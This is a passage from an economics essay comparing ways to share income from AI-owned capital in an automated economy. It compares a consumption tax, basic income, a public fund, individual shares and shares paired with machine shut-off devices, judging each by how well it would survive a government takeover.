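The tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging companies from investing in AI. This makes it a poor way to support the 99 in a fully automated economy. Suppose everything people buy counts as an AI service, and the owner spends 1,000 and reinvests the rest. A 10 percent tax would then raise about 8.5 for each of the 99, but each would pay 7.5 of that themselves. The tax makes more sense at the earlier stage for which Irwin and colleagues intend it, when people are still the main consumers.

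### Who should control the machines?

If a government can raise the money, there are several ways to share it, which Trammell and Ho compare by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. At the low end, the rich give voluntarily, perhaps because they expect one another to give and want to stay on good terms. No one seems to propose relying on this. A basic income gives people no control beyond their votes for the officials who tax and regulate the owners. A public fund, often called a sovereign wealth fund, makes the state a shareholder, so it gets dividends and votes in company decisions even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the dividends and any shareholder votes directly to individuals.

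Trammell and Ho add an extreme version in which people also hold devices that can shut down some of the machines. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be immensely risky if done badly. But it would give people something like the power to strike, and the other schemes can be judged by how much of that power they provide.

It helps to ask what each scheme would leave the 99 if a government allied with the owner took over and stopped their payments.

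| Scheme | Control in normal years | What the 99 would still have after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | None | Their savings |
| Basic income | Votes for those who tax and regulate the owner | Their savings |
| Public fund | Votes for those who manage the fund | Their savings, while the new government controls the fund |
| Individual shares | Their own votes and dividends | Their shares, until the government seizes them |
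| Shares and shut-off devices | The same, and the ability to stop some machines | A way to resist the seizure |

A public fund may give citizens more influence than scattered shareholdings as long as democracy works, because it can vote as one large investor, while small shareholders rarely act together. It could also earn higher returns than small savers. But anyone who captures the government would gain control of all the fund's shares at once. Shares held by individuals are harder to seize unnoticed, and those in foreign companies may be out of the government's reach.

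The size of the stake also matters. The owner could outvote 99 people who together held 6 percent of the shares, but Trammell and Ho note that companies can give minority shareholders a veto over certain changes. A veto over dividend cuts would give the 99 more leverage than their votes alone would.

A society could give people cash and let them buy shares if they want security. Each of the 99 could live on 50, as in Before, and save 25 a year. At a return of 5 percent, she would have enough after about 20 years to keep her income at 50 if the transfers stopped. At 30 percent, it would take less than four years. This assumes that the owner will sell her some of the machines and that nobody will seize them later.

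Many people would probably spend the money instead. Some would trust the payments to continue, and some would invest badly. Trammell and Ho also point out that widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a dominant owner. Each person therefore has too little reason to pay for this protection herself, much as she would for an army. This is a good argument for giving people at least some shares they cannot sell.

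By the measure used at the start of this section, a scheme that pays one of the 99 less could be much better for her if it is harder to take away. If a basic income of 75 had a 2 percent chance of ending each year, and individual shares reduced that chance to 0.5 percent, she should prefer the shares even if they gave her a total income of only about 42, or 28 with a discount rate of 1 percent.

No one knows how much any of these schemes would reduce the risk, but Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives a reason to set one up early. People may be able to win lasting rights while they can still strike or frighten a government. If they wait until nobody needs or fears them, they could not force the government to grant them those rights. Workers in the United States still have a good deal of bargaining power, since pay and benefits make up about half of all income there.
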